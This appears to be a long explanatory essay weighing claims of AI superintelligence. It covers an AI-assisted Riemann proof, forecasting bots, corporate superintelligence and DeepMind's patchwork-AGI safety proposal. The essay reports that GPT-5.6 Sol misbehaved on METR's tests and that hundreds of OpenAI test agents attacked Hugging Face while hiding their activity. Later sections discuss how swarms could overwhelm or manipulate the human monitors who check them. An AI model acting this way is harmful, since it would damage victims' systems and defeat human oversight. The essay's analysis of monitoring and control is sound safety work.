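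Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the reviewers ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that code in the original files couldn't interfere. This was a sensible precaution, given how GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved on METR's tests.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT successfully checked the shorter version. As of early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

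Understanding of the proof is further behind. Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and other people have posted expositions of more than 1,000 pages, written largely by AI. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if a certain weighted sum over primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, stays below a growth limit of about $T^{2}$. A single zero that violated the hypothesis would push the sum over that limit. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that the note doesn't prove the sum stays below the limit. The proof of that harder part remains in the Lean code.

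(Many reports also say that Claude's attempt at a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that this had been a joke, and apologised.)

### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails when applied to the integers. By Alpöge's own account, he replaced this tool with a chain of transformations, and Claude's part was to determine the length the proof required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also reports his warning that his description of Claude's part "might make zero sense", because he hadn't yet mastered it. MeteoWeb, however, says the chain itself was probably Claude's idea.

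Outsiders can't determine how much Alpöge contributed, because he hasn't released his prompts or his computing budget, but he seems to have mattered a great deal. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In an earlier attempt, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and got only a smaller result about the zeta function as a by-product, which also suggests that Alpöge's contribution was important. But the internal version of Claude that he used from October may have been stronger and may have had much more computing power.

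The obvious ablation would be to give Claude the problem without Alpöge, and then with a different number theorist. Anthropic could still do this if it has kept the old model. The test wouldn't work on future models because they will train on the proof, which is now public, and the same applies to any open problem once its solution is published.

If Alpöge is part of the system, it should be compared with other mathematicians who have spent years on the problem. Alessandro Masullo, who worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, released an incomplete 900-page draft on the same day. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Masullo himself says the draft isn't fit for submission. If it holds up, one person working alone will have proved the same theorem at about the same time.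 Alpöge and Claude's roughly six weeks of work, from October to November, would then show remarkable speed, but not an ability to prove what no human could. The six-week figure also slightly overstates their speed, because Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since childhood.

The proof's originality also matters, since Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, combined in a way nobody had managed before. At first glance, he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, which quotes both, adds that mathematicians value building theories as well as proving statements, and that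 it is unclear whether AI can build theories.

### Musk, LeCun and Altman

On 21 November, Elon Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. The next day he said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity, the hypothetical point when AI far surpasses people and accelerates technology. El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't say which model he meant.

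Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He said robots couldn't match an eight-year-old either. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence," he wrote, according to NDTV. Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that robotaxis already carry passengers.

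Musk's claim fails under either definition of superintelligence, because both require superiority in nearly all domains and mathematics is only one. Mathematics is an unusually deep domain, and skill at it may help with programming and AI research. This is a reason to look for superiority in those fields, but it would still have to be demonstrated.

LeCun's reply is weaker than it looks. Bostrom's definition concerns intellect, and a brilliant mathematician who can't move her hands is no less intelligent for being unable to drive. But driving is partly cognitive, and a system with cameras and working controls that can't predict what a cyclist will do lacks a mental skill. The failure would count for more under Google DeepMind's definition, which covers virtually all human activity. LeCun also compares different systems. Claude proved the theorem, while other companies' software drives the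 cars, so the cars' mistakes are very weak evidence about Claude. The phrase "nearly all" domains also allows a few exceptions.

His point about learning is better. A teenager needs very little practice to learn to drive, while car companies have billions of hours of data, which suggests that current methods learn inefficiently. This inefficiency would matter a lot under Chollet's definition of intelligence and much less under Bostrom's.

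Critics of Musk's claim can also point to tasks that don't require a body. Understanding AI suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. There are gaps even within mathematics. Explaining a proof clearly is a large part of a mathematician's job, and Buckmaster called the AI-written proof from his own project the most horrendous he had seen.

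At a conference in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the broader claim that AI had in most cases been less smart than the best scientists at the start of the year, and was now in most cases smarter. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg points out that he offered no specific evidence. The mathematical results support his claim for one kind of scientific work, where the question is precise and a computer can check the answer. But much of science depends on judgments that can't be checked this way. A biologist, for example, has to decide which experiment is worth a year of work, and whether a strange reading is a discovery or the result of a dirty instrument. To test the claim, scientists and an AI system could propose experiments in ten fields on equal budgets, and judges who didn't know the source of each proposal could compare the results a few years later.

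### An IQ calculated from rarity

Some people have tried to express feats like these on the IQ scale, which would allow for scores beyond the top of any test. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this by counting how many people can match the machine. If a share $r$ of people can,

$$\text{IQ}=100+15\,\Phi^{-1}(1-r)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into standard deviations on the bell curve. The post uses mathematics contests, because organisers publish how many people reach each level. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year. Some 7,000 a year qualify for a national contest called the AIME, or one in 600, which gives a "Math-IQ" of 144. Six join the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for a score of 170. Roughly one American every two years gets full marks there, which gives 177. AI systems got full marks in July 2026,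 so the post credits them with at least 177.

The arithmetic is right, and the label "Math-IQ" sensibly limits the claim to one subject, but the figure depends on the contest's rules. Every country may send six people to the Olympiad. Iceland has about 4,400 births a year, so a team member there is one in roughly 730, and the same formula gives 145. If the organisers allowed teams of twelve, the American score would fall from 170 to about 168 with no change in anyone's mathematical ability. The calculation also treats the many people who could have made the team but never entered a contest as unable to match the machine.

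The formula fails for the Riemann hypothesis. If exactly one of eight billion living people could match a system, the system's IQ would be about 195. If nobody could, $r$ is zero and the IQ is infinite. A pocket calculator would also get an infinite score for multiplying 50-digit numbers in a thousandth of a second. The Canary Institute acknowledges that the method works only while some people can still match AI.

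The same post describes a test that doesn't use human norms. An AI would count as superintelligent if it could write questions whose answers experts could easily verify but couldn't find with ordinary tools. Commenters pointed out that anyone can write such a question, without being clever, by multiplying two secret 300-digit primes and asking for the factors. Ordinary computers can't feasibly find the factors but can check them in a second. Real open problems avoid this flaw because nobody constructed them from a known answer. In July, for example, Anthropic's top model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years.

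### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can never prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It would pass any hour-long interview just by looking up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and that all the intelligence this machine shows belongs to its programmers.

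The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose, conservatively, that a person has 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 30 turns. The table would need entries for $1{,}000^{30}=10^{90}$ conversations, but the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Any real machine that handles such conversations must generate answers it hasn't stored, and doing that well is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

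Block knew about this objection. His point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be conceivable, and I think he is right about that. But the objection is more useful for judging evidence. It implies that behaviour is stronger evidence of thinking when a table of answers is less feasible. A table with 23 entries would get full marks on Uplift's test, but no table could have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one to put in it. Blind search can't explain the result either. If the short version offered just two plausible choices at each of its 76,000 lines, there would be about $10^{22{,}878}$ possible proofs to try.

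So something in the combination of Alpöge, Claude and their software narrowed the search enormously, and it's reasonable to call that thinking. Block's remark about the programmers is still a useful warning about composite systems, because we can't tell from the behaviour which part narrowed the search.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, has proposed a criterion that needs no test score. He calls a system *efficient* relative to a person, in some domain, if the person can't predict any systematic error in its choices. For estimates, this means that a person who learns the system's estimate $\hat{x}$ of some quantity $X$ has no reason to move away from it:

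$$E_{\text{person}}[X\mid\hat{x}]=\hat{x}$$

The system may still be wrong. Its estimate of the number of atoms in the sun might be off by 10%, but nobody could say beforehand in which direction. For actions, the criterion requires that the person can't point to an option that would serve the system's goals better. An amateur watching a strong chess program is in this position. If a move looks like a blunder, the amateur should assume that it has an advantage they missed.

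Researchers could test whether a system's errors are predictable by asking it for 1,000 estimates and letting people bet on the direction of each error before seeing the answers. Random guessing would win about 500 bets. If people won 560, almost four standard deviations more, they would have found a predictable flaw.

The criterion reveals weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. KataGo wasn't efficient relative to the researchers who knew it mishandled large rings of stones. The groups of Claude agents that kept choosing the worse job candidate also made a predictable error.

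A system can meet the criterion in one field and be useless in others. The stock market is roughly efficient relative to most people, because they can't predict tomorrow's share prices better than it does, but it can't prove theorems or write a letter. Whether a system meets the criterion also depends on who is looking for its errors. KataGo seemed efficient until somebody trained a program to search for its mistakes, so a claim that nobody can predict a system's errors is only as strong as the effort people have put into finding them. Judging a choice also requires knowing the system's goal, because a chess program designed to lose will seem to make many errors to anyone who thinks it was designed to win.

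### From a single score to superintelligence

The list below ranks evidence of superintelligence from weakest to strongest. It does not rank the systems by ability, so a strong system with poor documentation can appear near the start.

1. **One score on a test with a ceiling, without a record of attempts or helpers.** Uplift's full score belongs here. So does CollectivIQ's result on science questions.
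2. **A score next to a comparison that shares some of the system's advantages.** Thinkscape's 128 is at this level because its developers also reported a simulated vote.
3. **A score on unpublished questions, with the harness and cost stated.** Land's system on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 both qualify.
4. **A solution to a famous open problem that outsiders can check.** The Riemann proof is the best example, although its budget and Alpöge's exact share are unknown. OpenAI stated the scale of its Navier–Stokes run, but the origin of the approach is in dispute.
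5. **Many open problems, on a fixed budget, with every attempt counted.** Epoch's Erdős set can supply this kind of evidence. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would move up to this level if the company published its failures and its costs.
6. **Sustained superiority over the best human organisations in a whole field, on equal resources, with ablations that show where the ability comes from.** None of these systems has reached this level. The Go programs come closest, but their field is a single game, their opponents were mostly individuals, and even KataGo had a serious weakness.
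7. **The same superiority in many unrelated fields, including some that the developers didn't choose.** For example, one unchanged system might outperform the best mathematics institutes, drug companies, law firms and diplomatic services for several years, on budgets no larger than theirs. That would meet Bostrom's definition, and no composite system has come close to showing it.

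## How AI safety researchers have received these claims

AI safety researchers have mostly argued separately about whether groups of AI agents can be superintelligent and whether they are dangerous. A group can be dangerous without being superintelligent, so refuting a claim of superintelligence doesn't show that the group is safe. The argument about superintelligent groups is older than today's AI agents and began with whether companies could be superintelligent.

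### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Some writers argue that superhuman intelligence already exists, because a large company can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences, and because they are very effective at getting what they prefer. The essay counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, which makes every modern company a composite system. In an earlier discussion with the essayist, Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, objected that organisations are less versatile than people. A company that builds excellent aircraft is seldom also the best at composing novels or proving theorems.

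Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a group's ability to far outperform its best member depends on whether the work can be divided. Thousands of engineers can each design part of an airliner, but if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would probably not have played far above the level of its strongest player. He also cites Kasparov's win against the World. A company could now beat everyone by running KataGo, but the skill would come from the program. Yudkowsky adds that companies fail his efficiency criterion, because people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

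A comment on *are corporations superintelligent* defends the stronger claim that a clever enough organisation of ordinary people could emulate a greater mind. This is right in principle. A language model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time needs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations per token. If all eight billion people did one operation every ten seconds and passed on the results, they would produce a token about every 21 minutes. The group would be as clever as the model, though no member would need to understand anything beyond arithmetic. Real companies don't work like this, so we can infer little about them from this example. But it does show that a group's ability can exceed its best member's if the difficult part of the task is built into the method of organising them.

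The comparison with companies also comes up in arguments about danger. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in BuzzFeed that runaway capitalism threatens civilisation more than AI does. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander disliked Chiang's article but accepted that companies and hypothetical superintelligences may both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else people value. He put both in a wider class of non-human optimisers, which includes evolution.

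A shared tendency doesn't imply similar power. Yudkowsky lists several ways in which an AI could become more powerful than a company, including thinking faster, copying itself and rewriting its own methods of thinking. A company consists of people who have their own interests and may go to prison for what it does. AI Impacts makes the related point that a fence can stop people from spreading but is less likely to stop software.

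These differences limit how far the corporation argument applies to composite systems. Thinkscape and Uplift are like small companies, because their people think at human speed and can't be copied. A swarm of AI agents has neither limit, so it could be superintelligent even if no company is.

### A forecasting bot called superhuman

In 2024 the election forecaster Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 15 or 20 years to become superhuman at forecasting. That September, Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) that they had already built such a system. Their bot, FiveThirtyNine, combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search tool and gave a probability for any question a user typed in. They reported that it did better than experienced human forecasters. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who later co-wrote the ten-part definition of AGI, was a co-author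 of the paper.

They had tested the bot on past events, a method called backtesting. Backtesting gives results immediately, but the bot must not learn anything from after the date of the forecast. Suppose it has to estimate, as of 1 March, whether a minister will resign by June. A search limited to pages from before March may still return an old article whose sidebar now links to news of the resignation. The model's training data may also include that news, if they extend past the cutoff date the developer reports.

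Even a small leak can matter. Forecasters often use the Brier score, for which lower is better:

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70 per cent for events that happen 70 per cent of the time gets an average of 0.21. If a leak reveals the answer to one question in ten, and the forecaster gives those answers with certainty, the average falls to 0.189, a 10 per cent improvement without any better judgement about the future.

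Four days after the announcement, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It criticised this claim and three other papers for misleading the public about how well AI could forecast. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, and it disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. This commercial interest is a good reason to check its arguments, but the leaks were a real problem. Other commenters doubted that any search engine's date filter was reliable enough for such a test.

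Critics also questioned the human baseline. One thought crowds of 20 forecasters were too small to show the full benefit of pooling forecasts. The test also didn't check whether the forecasters had kept their forecasts up to date. If someone made a forecast in January and never returned to the site, a bot that read the news in March had an advantage unrelated to skill.

The bot's developers replied that they had filtered out leaked information more carefully than critics assumed, and Hendrycks stood by the word "superhuman". A critic answered that the original report should have included those details. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* suggested giving the bot an account on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and testing it on questions that were still open. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this kind of test the gold standard, because the answers don't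 exist yet and so can't leak. It also warns that a bot that does well on a benchmark may do worse on the questions people need answered.

These criticisms mean that the backtest couldn't establish how good a forecaster FiveThirtyNine was, but they don't prove that it was a bad one. Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman ability only in forecasting, which is a much smaller claim than superintelligence.

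### AI forecasting in 2026

Two years later, the claim is much more plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that AI forecasters are nearly as accurate as top humans and are improving quickly. According to the article, the next year or two should show whether they level off near that point, because world events are only so predictable, or go far beyond it.

In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that nobody has properly measured how AI compares with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. He works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The only leaderboard that compares the two is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and its superforecasters made their predictions two years ago. Today's models answer different questions, and any difference in difficulty would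 make them look better or worse than they are.

ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works roughly as a probability. The models can see that price. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown, so it was mostly repeating the market. This is the problem with the fourth premise again, because the accuracy came from the people who placed the bets.

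*The copier line* uses 423,396 forecasts on market questions to measure how much each forecaster improves on copying the market price. Copying would have earned 70.93 points on the benchmark's index, and 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse. The superforecasters' median forecast beat copying by 4.67 points, and an AI system called Cassi beat it by 5.67.

If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market price, about 13 would still look significantly better by luck in an ordinary statistical test. After a correction for this, no entry was significantly better than copying the market price. Cassi and the superforecasters both pass the ordinary test, which the analysis argues is the right one for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. The one-point gap between them is too small to show which is better.

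The Financial Times ran a different comparison, on decisions about American interest rates since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the test had controls against leaks, and the AI system only matched the market. An advantage may be hard to gain on interest rates because so many professionals bet on them.

Some comparisons favour the humans. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that an earlier ForecastBench result had compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A model that tied with the crowd would probably be better than the typical superforecaster. Thinkscape's IQ of 128 also came from comparing a group with individuals, but in that case the mismatch favoured the group being tested.

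The evidence from 2026 is consistent with AI forecasters being about as good as the best human forecasters, and Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years looks too long. A fair contest would give AI and human forecasters new questions on the same day, show the market price to both or to neither, and compare individuals with individuals.

### The "weak superintelligence" debate

At the end of 2025, a LessWrong post made the much broader claim that weak superintelligence had already arrived, and that people avoided admitting it by redefining "superintelligence" whenever AI met the definition.

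She cited a chart of IQ results on which the latest models scored above 100 on every test included. She also pointed to their breadth. She said AI could solve about half the problems in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in which the median entrant usually gets zero or one point out of 120, and the same models could play chess, write programs and compose poems. She also thought AI had begun to improve itself, because Anthropic trained Claude partly on Claude's criticism of its own answers. She considered this already "seed AI", an old term for an AI that improves AI, including itself.

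The simplest objection was to her definition. She had reasoned that if humans have the normal amount of intelligence, anything more is "super". One commenter replied that by that definition he was a superintelligence himself, and another quoted Bostrom's original definition. In the comments she set a stricter standard for the weak form of superintelligence: a system that beats almost any randomly chosen person at the things specialists are good at. That reasonably describes the models, but it is still far below Bostrom's standard, because the best specialists remain ahead of them in many fields.

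Another commenter brought up the 960-line program that passed IQ tests in 2003 and argued that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. For example, a person with a high vocabulary score is probably good at working out what words mean, but a model trained on the whole internet could get the same score because its training data included all the words. She answered that knowing more words is a real ability and that she cared mainly about what a system could do. Her answer defends the score as a measure of vocabulary, but her argument depended on it being evidence of something broader.

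Much of the discussion was about uneven abilities. A software developer wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could do perhaps half of the job, was incapable of the other half, and could barely run a vending machine. Someone replied that a second vending machine trial had gone much better, and that companies had done little to adapt their work to AI, although they would do so for a new employee.

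The author said she judged minds by their weakest areas. A great mathematician may be hopeless at composing a fugue or writing an advertisement, while a language model can do all of these passably. This is a good argument for calling the models general but a risky one for calling them superintelligent, because by the same standard the half of the developer's job that the model couldn't do should count heavily against it.

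Her critics also denied that Claude was improving itself in the relevant sense, because people chose the methods and checked the results. One commenter added that learning to correct its own mistakes doesn't make a model better at designing AI, so the gains may level off. She accepted the commenter's point as a valid quibble but maintained that AI output was already helping to improve later output.

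Some of these objections applied only to the models of the time. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so Opus 4.5's limitations are weak evidence about current systems. The objection from Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on the date, and LeCun later raised it when he answered Musk by pointing to driving.

### What the old definitions assumed

The two sides agreed on more than their wording suggests. One commenter granted that existing AI might meet some literal definitions of AGI or even superintelligence. But he thought it fairly reasonable to change those definitions, because the people who wrote them had assumed that a system with some of the relevant abilities would have the rest too, and this turned out to be wrong.

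Another critic wrote that engineers had built an intelligence much more fragmented than a human one, an idea the original poster adopted with delight. The same critic was willing to call the models general and weakly superhuman, but described them as specialised in meeting explicit targets. They can become good at almost any measurable skill, but the skill that the measurement was meant to indicate may improve much less.

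One reason to expect this to continue is that benchmarks and much of the training that improves models both need answers that a computer can check. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the tasks that developers can most easily train for.

Several commenters suggested replacing the old terms with practical ones, such as the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could do a large share of remote jobs with no more supervision than a human contractor. Someone else pointed out that the jobs on offer change as AI improves. By late 2025, AI could do many of the small jobs that people had advertised online in 2022, but people had stopped advertising them because they tried a chatbot first. Only the jobs that AI couldn't do were still on offer, so an AI might keep improving for years and always seem unable to do the available work. Fixing the list of jobs in advance would solve this, much as Genewein and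 colleagues fix the technology of the human experts in their definition.

Another proposed milestone was an AI capable of killing everyone. This would matter more than any test score, but it is extremely hard to test for. It also doesn't require superiority in nearly all fields, so a system could reach it without meeting any definition of superintelligence in this debate.

### Williams's complaint

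Andy E. Williams, who writes about what he calls decentralised collective intelligence, thinks that the AI safety community dismisses such proposals without examining them. In an exchange on LessWrong, he argued that the problem-solving ability of a group of AIs could grow much faster than the group's size if its members shared a precise way of representing meaning, and that humans might be unable to follow what such a group was doing. He concluded that people would need to raise their own collective intelligence to keep such a group safe.

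He also argued that the number of possible approaches to a problem grows explosively as more people and AIs work on it, while the community's capacity to evaluate them grows slowly. Reviewers who rely on consensus or insist on mathematics may then overlook the one approach that works.

The main reply came from a commenter who was interested in these topics but couldn't tell whether the work contained anything new, because it looked like marketing. The commenter asked for a version with actual mathematics and without ChatGPT's prose. Williams offered to send his algorithm, "semantic backpropagation", and some case studies privately. The commenter then posted a critique in which Claude asked for the claimed rate of growth, a definition of decentralised collective intelligence, an outline of the algorithm and a result that would prove the theory wrong. Williams answered with an assessment in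 which ChatGPT called such demands unreasonable for a forum comment.

Williams had a point about the commenter's reading. He said that several papers with simulations were under review, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the commenter had looked at them. But the requests were fair, because someone who has an algorithm can post it, and sending it by private message prevents everyone else from checking it. His argument about evaluation also supports the requests. If proposals multiply faster than reviewers, reviewers have more need of quick filters, and asking for the algorithm is a filter that takes little effort.

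One exchange is too little evidence to judge how a whole field treats outsiders. But the idea that groups of AIs may be more capable than their members is not taboo, since researchers at Google DeepMind have based a safety proposal on it.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. They call this a patchwork AGI. Most safety methods train, test or monitor one model at a time, so they could miss it.

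Their example is a financial report. One agent plans the work and has a second find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to analyse trends, and the first writes the summary. If no single agent can search, read the documents and run code, the group can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

Cost is a large part of their case. They expect many specialised agents that buy services from one another, because a business won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheap specialist is good enough. Common standards for exchanging requests would let agents discover what other agents can do. How quickly a dense network forms would depend on the cost of connecting agents and of replacing human work with theirs.

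General ability might accumulate slowly in such a network, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Either could happen without any company planning it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry more about networks that grow by themselves than about modular systems that one developer builds and can test.

They also consider networks that include people, and admit that this could make the idea trivial, since a system with a capable person in it can easily have general intelligence. They judge such a network by what the people do in it. If the agents set the goals and hire humans for narrow jobs, such as inspecting a building, the network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Uplift probably wouldn't qualify by this standard, because its mediators supplied much of the context and judgement.

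The Google DeepMind hypothesis is about future systems. According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, a Russian news report, the researchers acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence. They also accept that AGI may arrive as a single model. Their paper describes its safeguards as meant for a future large network of agents, not the present one.

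The case for specialists may have weakened since they wrote. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, splitting a fixed budget among several agents brought no general improvement, and stronger models seem to benefit less from teams. If one model can search, read and calculate by itself, the financial report doesn't require four agents. A network could still be preferable on price, because a cheap agent only has to be good enough for its task.

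### Testing groups instead of members

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for tasks that a group routinely solves and none of its members can solve alone. If these tasks cover enough different fields, the group has general intelligence. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that any coalition of agents can do, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents exchange messages, to find small groups in constant contact that may be turning into a stable "intelligence core".

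This standard resembles Rosenberg's, under which a group must beat its best member, but it also requires breadth. It has the same problem with budgets, because an agent that fails in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours. "Can't solve alone" therefore means little unless the tester states how much time and computing the agent had.

For judging danger, the standard is too narrow. Suppose that one agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking into a certain computer system. A tester who runs it once, or even twenty times, will probably conclude that it can't. If 1,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is

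$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx 0.993$$

or about 99 per cent. No agent has become cleverer, and any of them could have succeeded alone with luck, so this wouldn't count as a new collective ability. The owner of the computer would hardly care. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but testing the group is the only way to find out by how much.

CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that about 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. They divided the work and tried to hide their activity. Some urged others to accept "permadeath", even if that meant failing to reach their goals. David Krueger, a safety researcher whose organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told CBS News that a swarm may be better understood as a single mind, like a hive of bees.

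The incident is strong evidence that a swarm can do harm and cooperate without instructions. It doesn't show whether the swarm was one mind, and it didn't require superintelligence, since human criminals break into companies too. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test, as Krueger notes, so agents sold to the public may behave better. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, expects people to stay in control if they regulate who can use such systems and for what.

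Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade and cooperate inside a controlled market with four layers of protection. The first layer is the market's rules. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and might have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading after a sudden burst of activity. The other three layers are safety standards for individual agents, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation, including liability and insurance.

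Several layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 10 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. If every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten gets through. The researchers are aware that whoever controls the market's central machinery, whether a powerful company or the agents themselves, could switch off many protections at once.

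The researchers also think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its agents have to communicate and people can watch. The Hugging Face agents are partial evidence for this, since investigators could read their messages, but only did so afterwards. Safety checks cost money, so an agent that skips them can charge less. The researchers suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for, but concede that such risks are difficult to price in advance.

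### Whether human mediators make a collective safe

Uplift's developers believed they already had a safeguard, because human mediators took part in the system's thinking. A person who sees an idea before the system acts on it can object, and a system that waits for people can't do much damage quickly. This safeguard was probably quite effective for a small, slow project like Uplift, with well-meaning mediators.

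But the mediators could only influence the software's final choice, not veto it. If four mediators disliked a proposal, the software could still choose it by giving more weight to something else. The system could also apply stored human judgements about one situation to a different one, without anyone checking whether they still fitted.

The safety claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim of superintelligence. People can reliably stop a bad plan only if they can recognise that it is bad. If the mediators understood everything the mASI proposed, its ideas were probably not far beyond theirs. Otherwise, they might have approved a harmful plan because it looked sensible. Both claims can be true where a plan is hard to invent but easy to check, as with a formal proof, but a policy for a country can't be checked so easily.

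Speed makes these systems harder for people to oversee. OpenAI's mathematical swarm sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all would take 22,500 hours, so about 256 people would have to read without a break to keep up. Tomašev and colleagues include human approval for important decisions in their proposal, but warn that it may not be enough, because a very capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it. AGI Laboratory wanted Uplift's successor to work in real time, which would leave mediators less time to check it.

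Reading a random sample would help. If people read 1 per cent of messages and a harmful plan takes 100 messages to arrange, they have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those 100. If the plan takes 500 messages, the chance is over 99 per cent. They would still have to recognise the message as part of a harmful plan, and a single message about a file transfer may look innocent.

The mediators may also have bad intentions. A system that faithfully follows its human members is safe for other people only if those members mean them no harm. If three fraudsters had an mASI, mediation working as designed would let them supply context and approval for better frauds.

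The developers could have measured how much protection their mediators gave by having an experimenter mix harmful proposals, some obvious and some well disguised, in with the ordinary ones and count how many the mediators stopped. Repeating the test at ten times the speed, and with mediators who knew nothing about the project, would show where the protection starts to fail.
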